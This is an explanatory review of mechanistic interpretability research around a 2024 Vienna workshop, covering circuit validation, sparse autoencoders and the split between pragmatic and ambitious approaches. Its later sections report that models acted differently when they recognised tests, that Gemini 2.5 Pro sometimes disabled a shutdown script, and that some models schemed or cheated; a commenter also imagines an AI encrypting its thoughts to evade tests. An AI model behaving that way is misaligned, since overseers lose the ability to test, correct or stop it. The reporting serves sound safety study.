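For a network version, suppose component B copies the activation of component A, and the output is y = b − a. With a = 5, b is also 5 and y is 0. Setting B alone to zero changes y to −5, so the output depends on B, which in turn depends on A. But setting A to zero also sets B to zero, and y stays at 0. A diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to the output would therefore mislead a reader into thinking that changing A changes the output, even though each arrow is correct.

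When B depends on A and the output depends on B, the output does depend on A if B is a bottleneck. This means that every route from A to the output passes through B, and A can give B any of its possible values. Mueller expects few such bottlenecks among single neurons or attention heads, because the number of routes multiplies with every layer.

A researcher who keeps only components that affect the output can therefore lose the steps that lead up to them. Mueller gives the example of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. An earlier circuit for this behaviour included a layer-3 feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that fed into it. Mueller traced what activates that feature, instead of what changes the model's answer, and found detectors for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing lists. The search also found features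 for a citation format common in the data, so tracing activations can quickly add irrelevant features to the circuit diagram.

### Mueller's advice and the replies to it

Mueller recommends reading every arrow in a circuit as a purely local claim and keeping at least some components that affect only other components. Using more varied data and testing circuits on data that differs from the original in controlled ways would help separate these components from quirks of one dataset.

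To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends switching components on where they are normally off, as well as switching them off where they are normally on. In the two-neuron example, switching on either neuron when both are off raises the output from 0 to 10, so this search finds both. It would fail if the output needed both neurons at once, but switching off either one would then lower the output. Researchers can also switch off several components together, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test. Mueller therefore suggests using greedy searches and developing better methods on toy models with built-in redundancy.

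Mueller argues that circuit searches could miss components systematically, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. This would matter even to researchers who accept missing a few components to keep the search manageable. Effects in networks are matters of degree, and a search can miss a partial cause even if it has some effect on the output. That effect can be tiny when the output is near a ceiling, and researchers usually drop components whose effects fall below some threshold.

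Mueller concedes the strongest reply, which is that nobody had yet shown a case like the two simultaneous rocks in a large language model, and that components with similar effects usually add up, so each can be detected. Preemption, by contrast, had been documented by 2024. Mueller also considers other theories of causation but keeps the counterfactual one because researchers can run the counterfactual on a network, which is rarely possible in settings such as a clinical trial.

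### Later work on validating circuits

Mueller went on to lead a shared benchmark with Atticus Geiger, one of the Vienna organisers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a measure of task performance, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component patched. They compute f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network to all of it, and one of their two scores is the average distance of f from 1.

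On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, where lower is better, and a leading method that approximates the effect of patching each edge scored 0.03. Exact patching of one edge at a time scored slightly better, at 0.02, but on Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49 and the approximation scored 0.02. The researchers used fewer examples for the slow exact method, which may explain the gap. They also cite Mueller's earlier argument that the effects of single edges can be a poor guide to their joint effects. However, a method that considers many edges together did not score best either.

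*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the entries that did well on the benchmark combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects. The benchmark's faithfulness scores don't test whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit. In the two-neuron example, a circuit with only one of the neurons would get a perfect f of 1.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) address both localisation and backups. While patching some components, they hold some later ones at their normal values so that these cannot compensate. Ordinary patching gave the name movers in GPT-2 small an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With compensation blocked, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Mueller had expected simple removal to find the primary component and miss the backup, but here it wrongly ranked the backups above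 the name movers.

Their search method scores large sets of components first, then smaller ones. Across five tasks and three models, it beat the approximate patching methods at finding circuits whose removal destroys performance on one task but preserves it on the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) directly measured the same backups. Removing the name movers raised the backups' contribution to 1.68, compared with 0.39 for the remaining heads.

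Even when a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined a tiny network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. Larger models are harder to check this way. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used to search for a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

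*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence on the other side. The researchers removed the circuits they had found in four models, repeated the search, and found no compact replacement. But their method estimates each edge's effect separately, so it could still miss two backups that cover for each other.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) took groups of 12 neurons in three pretrained models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The answer to one question is Scar, which the models have to reach through Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the 12 neurons' activations from a simpler question about Simba made the models rank Simba above Scar. This method switched the preferred answer for 28 of 32 questions, and for 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to cause the switch.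 This undercuts any claim that one particular group is *the* mechanism, though it differs from the case of the two rocks, where removing either cause changes nothing. Separate subsets were more common when the model had lower confidence in its original answer.

Yavuz also found a group of neurons that looked convincing in one test but not in another. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about which city was correct.

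## The invited talks, the panel and the dispute over the field's direction

The invited speakers and panellists in Vienna included people on several sides of arguments that continued into 2026. Their papers and notes from around the time of the workshop show what each of them was working on, though not what they said on the day.

### What the speakers were working on

David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, opened the day. In 2024 his group was building NNsight, a software package for reading and changing a model's activations, and a shared service for running such experiments on models too large for most university computers. Companies usually let outsiders only send text to their models and get text back, which doesn't allow experiments such as patching an attention head. At the NEMI meeting that summer, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman presented NNsight as "A Transparent API for blackbox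 AI".

Bau also co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) with Samuel Marks, Aaron Mueller and others. They built circuits out of sparse autoencoder features instead of whole attention heads. To try these circuits on a practical problem, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely partly on gender. A person then read through the features in the classifier's circuit and switched off those related to gender, which made the classifier more accurate on biographies of men and women in both jobs. This is a real use of interpretability, though the researchers had created the flaw deliberately.

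Asma Ghandeharioun, of Google, had developed Patchscopes with colleagues including Mor Geva, one of the workshop's organisers. The method gets a language model to describe an activation in words:

1. Run the model on a text such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" and save the activation at the last word, at some chosen layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few names, each with a short description (Syria, a country in the Middle East, and so on), and ends with a placeholder such as "x".
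3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the activation at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue. It describes "x" as it described the other names, and its description is the reading of the activation.

Repeating this for each layer shows how the model builds up its representation of a name. In the Diana example, activations from the earliest layers produce a description of Wales, the country. Those from slightly later layers produce a description of the title, and then of Diana herself. The researchers also corrected some mistakes on two-step questions by patching the result of the first step into the place where the model needed it for the second.

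One drawback is that the description can include information the model writing it learned in training. If it adds the dates of Diana's life, they may come from that model's later layers and not from the saved activation. The basic form of Patchscopes does not check for this, whereas InversionView tests every candidate on the original model.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke last. That month he also published several short notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which the team asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In a note on the field's remaining hurdles, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have ranked superposition as the most important problem, followed by getting from understandable pieces to an understanding of a whole large model. Attention superposition, in which a model spreads one job over several attention heads, would have been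 a distant third. Sparse autoencoders had since brought so much progress on ordinary superposition that he thought it was time to take stock. He was optimistic because researchers could work on many of the remaining problems in parallel, whereas superposition had held up work on the problems that came after it.

Olah was less optimistic in his note on "dark matter". Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder that found 13 million features in a Claude model. Some of them represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there and about which streets cross. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If the same ratio holds elsewhere, the model has at least 1.3 billion features (100 × 13 million), most of them very rare. Rare features seldom appear in an autoencoder's training data, so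 without a large gain in efficiency it might never find most of them. Astronomers infer dark matter from its influence without observing it directly, and Olah suggested that researchers might have to study rare features in a similar way.

The estimate assumes that every coffee shop needs its own feature. A model could instead represent a shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, and far fewer features would then be missing. Nobody knew which was closer to the truth.

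Olah also corrected his team's earlier definition of a linear representation, which had mixed up the claim that each feature is a single direction with the claim that features add together and grow stronger by scaling. He cared mainly about the second. The days of the week, for example, might form one feature with several dimensions, in which midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Most existing methods could handle such a feature, but he wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board" if features did not add and scale.

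Jacob Steinhardt's talk was announced but did not appear on the final timetable. He spoke on "Scalably Understanding AI with AI" at a NeurIPS workshop later that year and sat on its panel with Neel Nanda and Atticus Geiger.

### The panel and the word "mechanistic"

The Vienna panelists had quite different backgrounds. Naomi Saphra, of Harvard, came from natural language processing (NLP), and Geiger had worked on theories of causal explanation for neural networks. Stella Biderman led EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open models such as Pythia for others to study. Arthur Conmy worked on circuits and sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind.

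That October, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguished four senses in which researchers use the word:

- The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, by which its internal representations turn inputs into outputs.
- The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals.
- The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the community that grew up around the term produces.
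- The broad cultural sense covers all research on interpreting AI, and language models in particular.

Some of the prize-winning work in Vienna falls outside the narrow technical definition. Park and colleagues measured angles between concepts, and Karvonen and colleagues scored chess features. Both measurements describe what a network represents, but neither involves intervening on the network. Some researchers want a still stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. Even the induction head would then be only a partial explanation, because it doesn't cover how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern.

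Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and used it publicly in 2020, when most interpretability research was about images. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier and which other researchers had begun to distrust. The contrast made sense in image research, but in 2021 his group moved to language models, where NLP researchers had been examining attention heads, neurons and internal representations for years. Many of the newcomers who followed came from outside NLP, drawn by the argument that understanding AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, and some argued against formal publication in case it sped up dangerous capabilities.

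NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods without citing them. For example, in a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited activation patching to ROME, a paper on editing facts in language models. Bau, who like Nanda was on the Vienna programme, had co-written it. Nanda classed the technique as mechanistic, though he didn't consider the paper mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to two earlier papers from 2020, one by Geiger and colleagues.

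Ignoring this literature caused practical problems as well as denying earlier researchers fair credit. NLP researchers had already learned that a badly designed probe can seem to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Critics of the first-prize paper found much the same thing in 2024, when random unembeddings gave them the same neat shapes.

The newcomers also had a case. Their work on induction heads explained how two attention heads act together, while earlier researchers had mostly described heads one at a time. Many NLP researchers did not know about the discussions on forums, so each group could easily take the other's absence for lack of interest. Nanda conceded that his community had not engaged with specialist NLP venues, whose preprint rules had put some people off. Saphra and Wiegreffe, from the older community, credited the newer one with making the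 subject popular and bringing in students and money, but warned that AI safety researchers might one day leave mechanistic interpretability and take some of that money with them.

### Sparse autoencoders in a fair fight

Part of that turn came within a year, starting with the "fair fight" that the Vienna organisers had asked for. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Conmy and Nanda, tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They expected the autoencoders to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

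The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts, using activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Some were harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. Others contained the text of a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as how many words it had. The test set of 3,850 prompts used different jailbreaks and different innocent disguises. The main results were:

| Detector | Prompts like the training data | New kinds of prompt |
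|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | failed to fit even the training data | much worse than the probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | good | clearly worse than the probe |

Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activation, so the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent. In that case, the autoencoder could be working as intended and the probe could be combining many features. Smith and colleagues pointed out that the autoencoder would still be no more useful for the task.

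The autoencoders did reveal formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as how often they ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before running the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes as well.

One task cannot settle the matter, but other studies, including AxBench, were finding similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, who included the Vienna organisers Nanda and Tegmark, tested sparse autoencoders in conditions where they thought the method should have an advantage: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers admit that they wanted autoencoders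 to win. Several times, they believed promising results until they found a stronger baseline and the advantage disappeared.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Real activations may have a different structure, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to language models. But the result is a reason to doubt that an autoencoder will find the true features whenever they exist.

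In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concluded that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations a researcher would not have thought of. When the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change, he concluded, they work less well than linear probes and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour). On this view, Bau and colleagues' gender experiment was a sensible use of autoencoders, because it required finding out what the classifier was relying on.

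### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda, Conmy and their colleagues announced a wider change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would now work on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It would measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which researchers can test on today's models and which stand in for future problems. In one such task, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to discover it.

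One reason was disappointment, as the team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations without knowing how useful a given improvement was. The errors showed no sign of going away, superposition across layers remained unsolved, and backup components kept spoiling causal experiments, as they had with the name movers in GPT-2 small. The other reason was that models had become more interesting. Some now schemed, cheated on tasks or noticed when someone was testing them, so researchers could study these behaviours directly.

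Their main example is Anthropic's 2025 pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, roughly "you are in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted this vector while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 per cent.

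This is good evidence that working with a model's internals can be useful for safety, since the ordinary tests had stopped measuring what Anthropic wanted to know. The figure of 8 per cent is less certain, because subtracting a vector can change more than the model's belief that it is being tested. The DeepMind team calls such side effects a core difficulty. Lindsey's team also found vectors that stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone, so the result depends on the choice of vector. The audit also gives little support to the older programme, since autoencoders did no better than the simple vector and nobody needed to know how the model recognised a test.

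The DeepMind team also recommends starting with the method that takes the least effort, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. While solving mathematics problems in one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. A detailed study of the model's circuits would have taken much longer and might have found nothing more.

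This approach still leaves room for curiosity, but Nanda's team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an exploration is leading anywhere. In one project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it came from. They found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. They then had the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back and check. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that the ordinary model was already able to check its work but not to identify when it should.

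### The case for full understanding

A few days later Leo Gao, OpenAI's head of interpretability, defended the older goal in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, a post he described as his personal opinion. NBC News' *At AI’s biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery* described the two announcements as a split among the leading companies, in the same week as the NeurIPS conference in San Diego.

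Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer at once which assumptions were wrong. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is scheming but careful. Gao also argues that AGI will probably be very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works can tell when it is likely to stop working, whereas a fix found by trial and error may fail without warning.

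He disputes that ambitious work lacks ways to measure progress. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, 1,664 in total, and leaves out the MLP layers. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Their test is also somewhat stricter, because they replace everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text, not just over similar prompts. But the comparison favours the new method, because the team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 circuit comes from GPT-2 small, which was not trained that way. Gao expects researchers can extend the technique to existing models, which would be a much more convincing result.

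Gao adds that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest existing measures of understanding. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for progress, though a sceptic could equally conclude that the goal is far away.

One commenter on the post questioned whether the goal makes sense, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than one person could hold in mind. Gao might reply that a person only needs to answer one question at a time, looking up the relevant parts of the model. But to be sure of the answer, the person would have to check that no other part of the model changes it, which again requires knowing the whole model. If a probable answer is enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, made a related point to NBC News, saying that deep learning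 models may have no explanation that a person could follow.

Another commenter defended Gao's side by describing a worst case in which an AI in effect encrypts its thoughts and passes every test until it is too late to stop it. Reading its written reasoning would reveal nothing, and a probe would work only if researchers already knew what to look for. Reverse engineering might also fail against such a model, but simpler methods would almost certainly fail.

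The two sides partly agree. The DeepMind team calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it, while Gao agrees that research needs regular feedback. They disagree about what that feedback should be. The DeepMind team wants to test ambitious methods on practical tasks, as with any other method. Gao wants to judge a circuit by how simple it is and how faithfully it matches the model, whether or not it is useful yet.

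The best direction for research also depends on how much time is left. Nanda and his colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years and care especially about the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. A supporter of ambitious research replied that a method is promising if ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, could make it work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more hopeful about timing, writing that researchers might understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model.

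Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 workshop in Seoul around this debate. Arcuschin Moreno had first-hand experience of the pragmatic approach from the "Wait" experiment.
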